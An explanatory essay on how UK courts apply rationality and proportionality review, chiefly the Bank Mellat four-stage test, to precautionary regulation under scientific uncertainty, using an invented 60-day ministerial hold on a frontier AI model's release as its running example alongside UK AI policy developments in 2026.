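# UK proportionality review of precautionary regulation under scientific uncertainty, and what it would require of a hold on releasing a frontier AI model

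## What a release hold is and how a UK court reviews one

A release hold is a legal order that stops a developer from making an AI model available for a fixed period or until the developer meets some condition. It would mostly concern frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability. No UK public authority has the power to make such an order, and no UK court has ruled on one. But UK courts have often reviewed restrictions that ministers and regulators placed on other businesses, such as sellers of alcohol and makers of medicines, because of harms that nobody had fully proved. Those cases allow a reasonable guess at how a judge would treat a hold.

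Suppose Parliament has passed an Act that lets a minister delay the release of any model that "may present a serious risk to the public". A developer announces a new model for 1 March. It gives government testers early access, and they find that with its safeguards off, the model can break into a simulated company network, though only in some attempts and never with anyone defending the network. The developer answers that customers will get the model with its safeguards on, and that rival products can do much the same. The minister orders the developer to wait 60 days. The developer loses customers with every week of delay, and it challenges the order in court.

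The two sides disagree about two kinds of uncertainty. Hazard uncertainty is doubt about whether the feared harm is real, how likely it is or how large. Effect uncertainty is doubt about whether the chosen measure would reduce that harm. For example, a driver hears a new grinding noise from one of the wheels the night before a long drive. The hazard is uncertain because the noise could come from a failing brake or a bit of gravel. The driver puts the trip off for two days, but the effect of the delay is also uncertain, because it makes the trip safer only if a garage is open and a mechanic looks at the brake.

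In the invented case, the hazard uncertainty is about whether the model would help criminals break into real networks, how often, and with what damage. The effect uncertainty is about what a 60-day delay would achieve. It might give the developer time to strengthen the safeguards, or network operators time to repair the weaknesses that the model exploits. If nobody uses the time, the delay only postpones the harm by two months, and it may not do that if criminals can download a similar model elsewhere. Both kinds of uncertainty apply to AI generally. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, reports continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to mitigate them. Evidence that reduces one uncertainty may not reduce the other. A judge could read a hundred pages of test results on what a model can do and still not know what a 60-day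 wait would achieve.

### Judicial review

The company can challenge the hold through judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it made the best decision. The company is the claimant, and the minister or regulator who made the order is the defendant. In England and Wales the claim goes to the Administrative Court, which is part of the High Court; Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own courts and procedures. A foreign company can sue just as a British one can. This matters because firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

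In the High Court the company must sue promptly, and within three months at the latest. It also needs the court's permission to proceed, which a judge gives if at least one of its arguments has a realistic prospect of success. The judge then works mainly from documents such as witness statements, test reports and officials' advice to the minister. Cross-examination of experts is rare, and nobody reruns the tests. The minister owes the court a duty of candour, which means disclosing the reasoning behind the order, including the parts that weaken the minister's case. The court therefore learns more about what the minister knew and why the minister acted than about whether the model is dangerous.

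The company can challenge the order on several grounds. It can argue that the minister had no power to make the order because the evidence did not meet the statutory threshold, which is the condition an Act sets for using a power (here, "may present a serious risk to the public"). It can argue that the minister acted unfairly, for instance by signing the order without hearing the company first. It can also argue irrationality, which means that no reasonable minister could have made this order on this evidence.

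It can also rely on the Human Rights Act 1998, which makes it unlawful for a public authority to breach Convention rights, meaning those rights in the European Convention on Human Rights that UK courts can enforce. Companies hold some of these rights too. A restriction on them generally has to be proportionate. Under the four-stage test that the Supreme Court set out in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* in 2013, the restriction must serve an important aim, help to achieve it, go no further than needed and strike a fair balance.

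The judge cannot take over the minister's job, and a ruling for the company does not establish that its model is safe. If one reasonable minister could have ordered the hold and another could have allowed the release, the order stands on the ordinary grounds, whichever decision the judge would have preferred. The human rights argument lets the judge look harder, because the judge must decide whether the restriction is proportionate, but even then judges give weight to the views of people who know the subject or who answer to voters.

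Parliament could also let companies appeal against a hold to a specialist tribunal, as some Acts do for other regulatory decisions. Some of these tribunals can replace the regulator's decision with their own. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, however, the Upper Tribunal must apply the same principles as a court in judicial review when it hears companies' appeals against certain notices from Ofcom, the communications regulator.

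### Challenging an Act and challenging an order

The remedy the company can win depends on whether it challenges an Act of the UK Parliament or an order that a minister made under one. No court can strike down an Act for breaching Convention rights. Judges must first try to read the Act in a way that respects those rights, so far as its words allow. If they cannot, they can only make a declaration of incompatibility, a formal statement that the Act and the rights conflict. The Act stays in force, and ministers and Parliament decide whether to change it. A court can, however, quash a minister's order, which then ceases to have legal effect.

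*A v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004) had both outcomes. After the attacks of September 2001, the government detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial under a new Act, and made a separate order suspending the Convention right that prohibited this. The House of Lords, then the highest court, quashed the order and declared the detention section of the Act incompatible with the Convention. Most of the detainees nevertheless remained in detention until Parliament replaced the scheme in March 2005.

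A release hold would normally be an order under an Act, so a court could quash it. This does depend on the drafting. If Parliament wrote into the Act itself that every frontier model must wait 60 days after testing, the minister who enforced the wait would only be doing what the Act required. The Human Rights Act protects a public authority in that position, and the company could hope for no more than a declaration, which would not release its model a day sooner. If the Act instead provided that the minister "may" order a delay of up to 60 days, a court could review every use of that choice. (Acts of the Scottish Parliament are different again. Courts can hold that one is not law if it exceeds the powers that Westminster devolved, and a dispute over minimum alcohol prices reached the Supreme Court in that way.)

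Even a quashing order may give the company less than it wants, because the minister can make a fresh hold that cures the fault, perhaps after a proper hearing or for 30 days instead of 60. Since the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022, a judge can also postpone the effect of quashing or limit it to the future. The judge must normally refuse any remedy if the company would very probably have ended up in much the same position without the minister's error. The court can also forbid an unlawful act, require a public body to perform a duty, or declare what the law is. An unlawful decision does not in itself entitle anyone to damages. The Human Rights Act allows damages for a breach of Convention rights, but the court awards them only where it thinks them necessary.

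With a hold this short, timing may matter as much as the legal merits. Under the ordinary High Court timetable, the minister has 21 days to respond to the claim, and another 35 days to file a full defence and evidence once a judge gives permission. That makes 56 days before any hearing, even if the company sues on the day of the order and the judge gives permission as soon as the minister responds. The court can shorten these periods, or decide permission and the whole case at one hearing. The company would almost certainly also ask for interim relief, a temporary order suspending the hold until the court decides the case.

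The judge would then have to compare two possible mistakes. If the court suspends a hold that turns out to be lawful, the company can release the model before judgment, and nobody can recall it once its weights, the numbers that let anyone copy and run it, are published. If the court instead leaves an unlawful hold in place, the company loses two months of sales and may never recover the money. In *Factortame (No 2)* (1990), Lord Goff said that a court should not ordinarily stop a public authority from enforcing what looks like valid law unless the challenge appears strong enough to justify such an exceptional step. That case concerned an Act, but a judge would probably be similarly cautious about an order made for public safety, especially if the release would be irreversible. The hold might then expire before judgment. Courts tend to avoid disputes that no longer matter to the parties,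 but a claim for damages or the likelihood of another hold on the next model would be a good reason to continue.

### The UK position in December 2026

None of this could happen yet, because nobody has the power to order a release hold. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023, could supply the evidence for one. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), that it has more than a hundred technical experts. It tests frontier models because developers choose to let it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that AISI "is not a regulator", and that while developers cooperate only by choice, nothing ensures that they will let it see a new model before launch, that they will report incidents, or that anyone will act if officials and the company disagree about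 whether a model is safe. AISI can warn that a model is dangerous, but the warning would not restrict anyone, so a court would have no order to quash.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) describes many regulators, each responsible for some AI harms, and no single body that coordinates them. So it is not obvious who would issue a hold, even if Parliament wanted one.

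The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws for the parliamentary session, contained no AI bill. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The seventh is the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment. Three others directly affect a hold, namely that the state has no statutory power to demand access to a model, developers need not produce evidence of safety before release, and safeguards for irreversible releases are insufficient. Filling only one of these gaps could make another worse. A minister who could halt a release but could not demand access would have to defend the hold using only what the developer had agreed to share. A developer that feared a hold would then have a reason to share less.

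The government has the customary two months, until mid-January 2027, to reply to the committee. Ministers' statements so far have been mixed. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, a far more drastic measure than a hold. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported the government's answer that this was not the right approach. Later that month Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and in the October speech promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

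On 30 November Burnham put forward four principles for an international agreement, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve good ends and stay out of the hands of bad actors. A power to delay releases would fit the first and third principles, but the announcement does not propose one. In it, the government asks companies to be transparent, offers them AISI's help with testing, and promises to pass one bill, on cyber security in essential services, data centres and IT providers. Burnham told MPs that he was acting partly on a letter from AISI, the government's own expert body. In the passages he read out, transcribed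 in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), AISI says it is "highly uncertain" about how far AI might outrun human control.

A week later the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected both a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI and a legal duty to submit models for independent testing before release (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He worried that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator is created. In October, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, had described AISI as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder.

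Reynolds's argument is mostly about effect uncertainty. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports him saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear, though he did not call the dangers imaginary. If Parliament created a power to hold releases, a developer's lawyers would surely quote him. They could add Narayan's remark in October that openly distributed models make it impossible for Britain to be an island. Governments may change their minds, and a court would look at the evidence behind the particular order, but the minister defending it would need to explain what a delay in Britain achieves when the developer, and perhaps the attacker, is abroad. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, offers a partial answer, which is that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That works better for harms caused by customers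 using the model in Britain than for an attack launched from abroad.

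## When a court applies proportionality and when it asks only whether a decision was rational

The developer in the invented case has no automatic right to have a judge decide whether a 60-day hold was proportionate. A claimant can argue in almost any judicial review that a public body acted irrationally, but can argue that it acted disproportionately only if a Convention right or some other legal rule brings proportionality into the case. In *Browne v Parole Board* (2018), a former prisoner complained that the Board had wrongly refused to release him. The Court of Appeal held that the common law test is rationality "for now at any rate", even where a decision affects a fundamental right such as liberty. The quotation comes from 11KBW's *Court of Appeal confirms applicability of ‘Wednesbury test’ in judicial review claims*, a note by the chambers of the Board's barrister.

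The explanation is partly historical. In *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality* (2026), Lord Reed, President of the Supreme Court, traces the test to German administrative law, from which the European courts took it, and says that Britain had no parallel concept. British courts formally recognised proportionality as a ground of review only in 2001, the year after the Human Rights Act came into force.

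### The routes to proportionality

The Human Rights Act is still the main route to proportionality review. If a hold interferes with a Convention right that the state may limit, the minister has to show that the interference is proportionate. The court first checks whether the interference had a proper basis in law, and the case ends there if it did not. Lord Reed gives the example of Craig, whom the United States wanted to extradite. Craig won because the government had unlawfully failed to bring into force a protection that Parliament had enacted, so the Supreme Court never reached proportionality. A developer could win in the same way if the minister had no power to impose the hold.

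Parliament can also write proportionality into the Act that creates the power. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a minister may impose terms on a company takeover only if the minister "reasonably considers" them necessary and proportionate to the risk. In 2022 a minister used this power to make the investment group LetterOne sell Upp, a fibre broadband start-up, because Russia might put pressure on the group's ultimate owners. In *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2024), Mrs Justice Farbey upheld the order.

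A release hold under an Act like that one would raise proportionality even if it affected no Convention right. *First Principles*, an Administrative Law Matters blog post on *Bank Mellat*, notes Lord Reed's suggestion in that case that when Parliament refers to proportionality in a statute, it has the modern case law in mind. The surrounding words still matter, because "reasonably considers" leaves the judgment with the minister, and a court might ask only whether the minister's view was reasonable. Other duties are weaker, such as the one in the Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006, which requires many regulators to "have regard to" the principle that they should act proportionately. They can do that and still decide that something else matters more.

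The third route, through EU law, has nearly closed. Proportionality is a general principle of EU law, and while Britain was a member, a company could use it to challenge national measures within the scope of that law. The dispute over minimum alcohol prices reached the courts partly on EU-law grounds. After the Brexit transition period ended in December 2020, claimants could no longer rely on the general principles to quash legislation or official conduct. Courts still interpreted EU-derived legislation in line with those principles, according to the official notes to the Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023. Section 4 of the Act ended this use too, by abolishing the general principles in domestic law from the start of 2024.

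The abolition does not apply to acts or events that occurred before the end of 2023, even if the litigation came later. It also does not apply where the UK must apply EU law to implement the Withdrawal Agreement, the parallel agreement with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, or the Swiss citizens' rights agreement. Under section 28 of the Finance Act 2024, courts still use the general principles to interpret VAT and excise law, but not to quash it.

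A developer facing a hold under a new AI Act could not rely on EU-law proportionality, unless perhaps the hold implemented EU rules on goods that still apply in Northern Ireland. The 2023 Act left the word "proportionate" in EU-derived laws that remain in force, so a claimant can still rely on it there as an ordinary requirement of the legislation. Some of the closest precedents on scientific uncertainty are EU-law cases. A judge reviewing a hold could borrow their reasoning about evidence, but would need a different legal reason to apply proportionality.

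### Which rights a hold might affect

The more promising right for a developer is the peaceful enjoyment of possessions, in Article 1 of the First Protocol to the Convention. The Article expressly protects companies as well as people. LetterOne's shares in Upp were plainly possessions, as was the boat that ministers detained under sanctions in *Shvidler*. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Shvidler* (2025) discusses that case, which concerned both property and private life.

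An unreleased model is a harder case. The developer has some property in it, since intellectual property can be a possession and the model may contain copyright material or trade secrets. But under the minister's hold the company keeps the model and can still run, test and improve it on its own computers. It loses 60 days of sales, and the European Court of Human Rights does not generally treat future income as a possession until somebody has earned it or has an enforceable claim to it. In *Breyer Group v Department of Energy and Climate Change* (2015), which concerned a proposal to bring forward cuts in solar subsidies, the Court of Appeal accepted that firms' existing contracts were possessions. A developer that had signed up customers for 1 March would therefore have a better claim than one that only expected to get them, even if both lost the same amount.

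The government might accept that a hold interferes with property, as it did for the order in LetterOne's case, although both sides there agreed that not every order under the 2021 Act would. A hold would probably count as control of the company's property rather than deprivation of it, because the company could still make meaningful use of the model. Farbey did not need to choose between the two labels, since the order had to be proportionate either way. The difference may matter more for compensation. LetterOne took that issue to the Supreme Court, which listed the appeal for 10 November 2026. The question, set out in the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of L1T FM Holdings UK Limited and another)* (2026), is whether the state can deprive someone of possessions without ensuring that they recover market value, if paying it would not undermine the policy. Because that question concerns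 deprivation, a win for LetterOne might do little to help a company whose model was only delayed.

The developer could also rely on freedom of expression under Article 10, which covers the means of communication as well as the content, and protects people who want to receive information. This argument looks strongest if the company plans to publish the model's weights with a technical paper, because it would then be giving information to anyone who wanted it. It looks weaker if the company is selling access to a service that operates customers' computers. It is unclear whose expression a model's answers are, and no UK court appears to have decided whether releasing a model counts as expression.

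Even if it does count, the minister objects to what the model can do to a computer network, not to an opinion. Lord Reed notes that the European court leaves states relatively little room to restrict political debate but defers to them much more on economic policy and national security. A hold on a model that can hack would be closer to the second group. The developer's lawyers would surely argue both rights anyway, because if both fail and the Act does not itself require proportionality, they can argue only that the decision was irrational.

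### Rationality review

The traditional rationality test comes from a 1947 case about a cinema. The council in Wednesbury let it open on Sundays on condition that it admitted no children under 15. The owner challenged the condition in court and lost. Lord Greene said that a court could interfere if a decision was "so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could ever have come to it". Lawyers still call this *Wednesbury* review.

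Judges were applying the rationality test more flexibly long before proportionality arrived. Lord Carnwath's *From Rationality to Proportionality in the Modern Law* (2014) describes how the House of Lords introduced "anxious scrutiny" in 1987 for decisions that threatened life or other basic rights, and how by 2000 the courts recognised a "sliding scale" of review. Courts are least strict with decisions such as how to divide public money among councils. In a 1985 case brought by Nottinghamshire County Council, the House of Lords would not examine spending guidance that the Commons had approved unless the minister had acted in bad faith, for an improper motive or absurdly.

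*KP v Foreign Secretary* (2025) is a recent example of strict rationality review. The claimant was a Sri Lankan Tamil with serious mental health problems, stuck on Diego Garcia, a British territory with no permanent population. The Home Secretary would not admit him to Britain and was looking for another country to take him. Mr Justice Chamberlain held that the danger to the man's life and health called for stricter review, although he had no legal right to enter the UK. According to Public Law for Everyone's post on the judgment, *KP v Foreign Secretary* (2025), stricter review means that the judge examines the reasoning more rigorously for flaws and expects a stronger justification for the result. In principle, only one decision may be rational.

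The claimant still lost. The judge thought the Foreign Office was better placed to assess whether another country might accept him, since that was a prediction about diplomacy, and also gave weight to ministers' views on public safety. The post distinguishes how much a minister has to justify from how readily a judge accepts the justification, so a minister can have a lot to justify and still receive considerable deference.

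A developer would struggle to get review this strict. Sixty days of lost sales are much less serious than a risk of death, though a small company that might go bankrupt would have a stronger argument than a large one that the consequences are grave. The public interest weighing against the developer would also be safety. A court seems most likely to apply ordinary *Wednesbury* review or something slightly stricter.

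### The argument over replacing it

If judges can make rationality review this demanding, they may not need two tests. The Supreme Court came close to merging them in *Kennedy v Charity Commission* (2014), in which a journalist wanted documents from the regulator's inquiries into a charity. Lord Mance said the common law no longer insisted on one rigid test of irrationality and that "the nature of judicial review in every case depends upon the context" (quoted in Public Law for Everyone's *Common-law constitutionalism and proportionality in the Supreme Court*, 2014). He thought both tests involve weighing, and that the advantage of proportionality is "an element of structure" (quoted at more length in Daly, *Wednesbury and Proportionality*). A judge applying proportionality must consider suitability, necessity and balance separately, and so has to show where the decision went wrong.

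In *Pham v Home Secretary* (2015), the Home Secretary had stripped a terrorism suspect of British citizenship. Lord Sumption doubted that the proportionality and rationality tests would differ much in a case where so much was at stake for the individual.

Later that year, the court was more cautious. In *Keyu*, relatives of unarmed villagers killed by British soldiers in Malaya in 1948 challenged the government's refusal to hold a public inquiry, and asked the court to replace *Wednesbury* with proportionality. Lord Neuberger said that such a change could have profound constitutional consequences and that nine justices should consider it, rather than the five hearing the appeal. Public Law for Everyone's *How many Supreme Court Justices does it take* (2015) objects that this assumes a starker choice between the two tests than the court had described in *Pham*. The objection is sound for the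 cases with most at stake. But it would be a real change if public bodies had to justify to a judge the balance they struck in every ordinary licensing or spending decision.

In *Youssef* (2016), a man whose assets were frozen under United Nations sanctions argued that the court should apply proportionality at common law because the freeze interfered with his property. Lord Carnwath declined to decide the point but hoped for an authoritative review "in the near future", according to UKSC Blog's *Youssef v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs*. Two years later, in *Browne*, the Court of Appeal said that widespread change would require the Supreme Court to overrule earlier cases. In 2025, Chamberlain again left open the relationship between proportionality and rationality.

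Rylatt and Tomlinson (2016), in *Neuberger's Novelties*, complained that nobody could produce a modern definition of rationality review that both had legal authority and matched what courts did. That makes borderline cases hard to predict, but it doesn't help a developer much, because the High Court has to follow *Browne* and a 60-day hold would end long before the Supreme Court could reconsider the law.

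### One thin file under both tests

Suppose the minister's file on the invented model contains only a four-page summary of the government's tests and one sentence on the purpose of the delay, "to allow time for mitigations". According to the summary, the model broke into the simulated network in three attempts out of ten, with safeguards off and nobody defending. Nobody has estimated what network operators could repair in 60 days, or considered letting the developer sell access with the safeguards on while keeping the weights private.

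Under rationality review, the company must persuade the judge that no reasonable minister could have made the decision. Three successes in ten is some evidence of danger, and a reasonable minister could believe that a delay would give people time to prepare. The gaps in the file would probably not make the decision unlawful. The minister must take reasonable steps to find the relevant information, but the court intervenes over a missing inquiry only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Farbey applied this rule in rejecting LetterOne's complaint that the minister had not obtained a further report from the National Cyber Security Centre on a milder remedy. The centre had already given its assessment by other means, and it was one of many advisers.

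The company has a better chance of winning by showing an error in the reasoning. If the summary had left out that the safeguards were off, the minister would have misunderstood the main piece of evidence. The judge would consider only what the minister personally received, so a stronger AISI report that officials had but did not pass on could not make the decision rational.

Under proportionality, once the company shows that the hold interferes with a right, the minister has to justify it. The judge personally decides whether the justification is good enough, while giving weight to the minister's view. The judge must also consider whether a milder measure would have worked and whether the hold's benefit outweighed its harm. The file has almost nothing on either question. Government lawyers could try to fill the gaps with witness statements, but a judge has less reason to defer on a balance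 that the minister did not weigh when making the decision. The hold that survived rationality review might well fail here, most likely because the minister could have let the company sell access while keeping the weights private.

LetterOne's case seems to point the other way. Farbey applied both tests to the same evidence, and LetterOne lost on both. She called the difference between rationality and her own assessment of fair balance "conceptually sound but in practice small". But this was a national security case that depended on predictions. Officials had also written separate assessments of the risks, the possible remedies and the company's representations, and had explained why a detailed package of milder measures would not be enough. The judgment suggests that a decision supported by a good file will pass either test, but it is much weaker evidence of how the tests would apply to a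 decision with a poor file.

The two tests can produce opposite results, as they did for the ban on gay people in the armed forces. In *R v Ministry of Defence, ex parte Smith* (1995), the Court of Appeal applied a strict form of rationality review and upheld the ban. Four years later the European Court of Human Rights found that the ban breached the right to private life, and criticised the British test for being so hard to satisfy that it effectively excluded the question of proportionality. Under proportionality, a minister can lose even when security is at stake. In February 2026 the Divisional Court held that the ban on the protest group Palestine Action should be quashed, partly because the Home Secretary had not struck a fair balance with Convention rights. She intended to appeal (Metzer, 2026, *Divisional Court quashes Palestine Action proscription*).

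Proportionality review can occasionally favour the government. The judge mainly considers whether the restriction itself is justified, so bad reasoning does not necessarily make it unlawful. In *Belfast City Council v Miss Behavin' Ltd* (2007), the House of Lords upheld the refusal of a licence for a sex shop although the council had not properly considered the owner's Convention rights. A minister who gave muddled reasons for holding back a clearly dangerous model might prefer that approach to close scrutiny of the reasoning.

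Treating similar companies differently without explanation would count against a hold under either test. The Treasury shut Bank Mellat out of the London markets because people involved in Iran's nuclear programme might use the bank without its knowledge. Lord Sumption, for the majority, thought that comparable banks posed the same risk, and called the order "irrational in its incidence and disproportionate" (quoted in Administrative Law Matters). Lord Reed disagreed, partly because other Iranian banks with British subsidiaries were already under controls of some kind. The developer in the invented case says that rival products can do much the same as its own. If that is true, and the minister has left the rivals alone, the minister needs to explain why in the file.

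## The four questions of the Bank Mellat test

In October 2009 the Treasury ordered every financial firm in Britain to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank that did much of its international business through London. The Treasury feared that the bank's services would help Iran build nuclear weapons. The bank sued, and the Supreme Court's judgment, *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013), became the usual starting point for proportionality in British courts.

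The Treasury made the order, called a direction, under the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008. The Act allowed this if the Treasury reasonably believed that the development of nuclear weapons in a foreign country posed a significant risk to Britain's national interests. The Treasury did not have to believe that a particular bank had done anything wrong, and its direction could name anyone who did business in Iran. It could have told British firms to check Bank Mellat more carefully, to monitor its transactions or to report them. It chose the most severe option, a ban on all business with the bank.

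Parliament had put three safeguards in the Act. A ban would lapse after 28 days unless Parliament approved it, its terms had to be proportionate to the risk, and anyone affected could challenge it in the High Court. Parliament approved the ban on Bank Mellat within weeks. It expired automatically after a year, by which time an EU asset freeze had replaced it. The bank estimated that it lost about $25 million a year in revenue. It also lost important relationships with other banks, and could not withdraw €183 million it had deposited with a London subsidiary.

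The Supreme Court ruled in June 2013, more than two years after the direction expired. The bank then claimed damages, and the Treasury settled the claim in 2019.

### What the government has to show

Lord Sumption, who gave the lead judgment, said that the court must make "an exacting analysis of the factual case advanced in defence of the measure" (quoted by UK Human Rights Blog (2013)). The judge has to answer four questions:

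1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
3. Could the government have used a less intrusive measure?
4. Given all this, and how badly the measure affects the person, is there a fair balance between that person's rights and the interests of everyone else?

The government loses the case if it fails to satisfy the judge on any one of the four questions. Lord Sumption added that the questions overlap in practice, because the same facts tend to be relevant to several of them.

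Lord Reed wrote a longer account of the test, which he took mainly from Canadian cases. He was in the minority in thinking the Treasury should win, but Lord Sumption said he disagreed with nothing in Lord Reed's description of the test. Judges therefore cite both versions.

Governments rarely lose on the importance of the aim. In Bank Mellat, the aim of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons was clearly important enough. A measure might fail here if its real purpose were to punish an unpopular group or save officials some work. More often, a badly described aim causes trouble at the later questions. If a minister says that a release hold is meant "to protect the public from AI", the developer can suggest many other ways to do that. If the aim is "to keep this model off the market for 60 days", no alternative could achieve it, and a judge would probably see that the minister had described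 the measure instead of its purpose. A better aim would be to give network operators time to repair the weaknesses that the model exploits.

A measure is rationally connected to its aim if it can contribute to that aim, even if it doesn't solve the whole problem. When a measure fails on this question, it is usually because nobody can explain how it would help, or because the government treats people differently in a way that makes no sense given the aim. Much of the argument over effect uncertainty falls under this question.

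The question of whether a less intrusive measure was available is harder for the government, because the developer can propose as many alternatives as it likes. Lord Reed cited the American judge Harry Blackmun's warning that a judge would have to be unimaginative not to think of something slightly milder in almost any case. Lord Reed therefore held that an alternative counts only if the government could have used it "without unacceptably compromising the achievement of the objective". Lord Sumption agreed, noting that effectiveness and intrusiveness are usually matters of degree and that a milder measure will often be a little less effective.

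Suppose network operators could repair 90% of the weak points during a 60-day hold and 80% during a 30-day hold. The shorter hold achieves less, so a minister could say it is no real alternative. Under Lord Reed's version, the judge must still decide whether the loss is unacceptable. It probably is if the weak points left unrepaired are in a hospital's network, but probably not if they are in a few abandoned test servers. The government's case is weakest when there is an obvious alternative that no official considered.

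The last question is whether the measure strikes a fair balance, and Lord Reed's wording is more precise than Lord Sumption's. Lord Reed would weigh the severity of the measure's effects against the importance of its aim "to the extent that the measure will contribute to its achievement". The balance therefore depends on how much of the harm from a nuclear bomb or a large cyberattack the measure is likely to prevent, not only on how terrible that harm would be.

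Lord Reed took this distinction from a Canadian case about the Hutterian Brethren, a religious community whose members objected to being photographed. Alberta had made photographs compulsory on driving licences, to prevent identity theft. It is one thing to decide that preventing identity theft can justify some limit on religious freedom. It is another to decide that photographing these few drivers would prevent enough of it to justify what it cost them. (Alberta won, by four votes to three.)

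A British example is *Quila v Home Secretary* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that the government had not justified raising the minimum age for a marriage visa from 18 to 21. The government hoped to deter forced marriages, but nobody knew how many the rule would deter, and it was certain to separate many couples who had married freely. Lord Wilson called the rule a sledgehammer and said that the minister "has not attempted to identify the size of the nut". Forced marriage was a real hazard, and the rule might well have prevented some cases. But without even a rough estimate of the benefit, the minister could not show that it outweighed a large and certain harm.

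### Why the direction failed

Five of the nine justices held that the direction was disproportionate. According to the court's press summary, *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), their two main difficulties were that the Treasury had not justified singling out this bank and that its case in court differed from the one ministers had put to Parliament.

Ministers had told Parliament about Bank Mellat's own dealings with organisations connected to the nuclear programme, but the argument in court rested on the more general risk that a bank could unknowingly finance nuclear procurement. A bank that finances a shipment of pumps sees invoices and shipping papers, and may never learn that the buyer is a front company or that the pumps will end up in a uranium plant. The High Court judge had found that this risk was inherent in banking, and that Bank Mellat's access to London was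 no more dangerous than that of comparable banks. The risk was therefore as good a reason to shut out those banks as to shut out Bank Mellat, but the Treasury had left their access in place.

Lord Sumption compared this with *A v Home Secretary*, the 2004 case about detention without trial. The threat from terrorism was real, but the government was detaining only foreign suspects when some British suspects were dangerous too. A measure can address a real danger and still be unlawful because it chooses arbitrarily whom to restrict.

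The direction failed because the majority found that the same uncertain hazard existed at banks the Treasury had left alone, not because the Treasury lacked proof that Bank Mellat would help to build a bomb. The majority was willing to accept a good deal of uncertainty about the hazard. Lord Sumption allowed the Treasury "a large margin of judgment" and described the consequences of nuclear proliferation as "quite serious enough to justify a precautionary approach".

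A developer could use this argument only if its rivals' models were comparable. The minister could answer it with test results showing that the developer's model broke into networks that the others could not. The argument is also risky for the industry, because a minister who loses on this point can make a new order that covers every developer.

Lord Reed's dissent is strong. He thought there were good reasons for not including every other Iranian bank, and that the facts showed the choice was not arbitrary. Governments often deal with a danger one source at a time. If the Treasury had to ban every comparable bank or none, it might have to choose between doing far more harm to business and doing nothing about a nuclear threat. Closing one large channel through London could also make Iran's nuclear programme harder to finance, even while others stayed open. Lord Reed also thought it was not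 decisive that the government's arguments had changed since it spoke to Parliament. If the court must judge the measure itself, a minister's poor explanation of it does not make it disproportionate.

Eight of the thirteen judges who considered the point shared his view that the direction was proportionate: the High Court judge, all three judges in the Court of Appeal and four Supreme Court justices. The other five prevailed because they were the majority in the Supreme Court. The two sides there agreed about the law and about the Treasury's wide margin, but reached opposite conclusions.

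The justices might have agreed on the result if the Treasury had explained itself better at the start. A government can defend a partial measure if it says why it is starting with one company and what it is doing about the others. The Treasury instead gave Parliament reasons based on the bank's own conduct, and then had to defend its choice of bank on other grounds.

### Notice before the order

The bank also complained that the Treasury had not warned it. Six justices held that the Treasury should have told the bank about its plans and let it respond. Lords Neuberger and Dyson supported the bank only on notice, Lord Carnwath supported it only on proportionality, and Lords Hope and Reed would have rejected both complaints.

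The majority based the duty to give notice on the common law, so it did not have to decide whether the Convention also required notice. Fairness generally requires a minister to give a person the chance to respond before making an order that targets them. There are exceptions if the Act rules this out, if consultation would be impractical, or if a warning would defeat the purpose of the order, but none applied here. The bank could rearrange its affairs just as easily after the direction as before it, so the Treasury gained nothing from secrecy. The Treasury could also have shown the bank beforehand the material it later had to disclose in court.

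The Treasury pointed out that the bank could go to court afterwards, but the majority thought this inadequate because the direction took effect almost at once and did serious damage. It also didn't matter that the direction took the form of legislation and needed Parliament's approval, because it actually restricted named businesses.

The three dissenters thought the court was rewriting the Act. Parliament had laid down a detailed procedure with no hearing in it, and had prevented the targets from taking part when it considered a direction, giving them a right to go to court instead. The dissenters also worried about making the Treasury decide, case by case, whether a warning was safe. That concern is reasonable, since a mistake could give someone time to move money.

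The majority's rule would probably apply to a hold on a single developer, unless the Act excluded it. But warning the developer could sometimes defeat the purpose of the hold. A developer that planned to publish the model's weights could do so within an hour of receiving the minister's letter, and nobody could reverse that. A developer that planned only to sell access through its own servers would gain much less by releasing early, because the minister could still order it to switch the service off. Parliament could avoid the problem by allowing a standstill of a few days, during which the developer could not release the model and the minister would have to hear its objections.

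### *Shvidler* and effects that nobody can measure

Twelve years later, in *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the same four questions to sanctions against Russia. Ministers impose these sanctions on people to influence somebody else, and Lord Sales and Lady Rose begin their judgment by noting that the people sanctioned are not alleged to have done anything wrong, criminal or otherwise.

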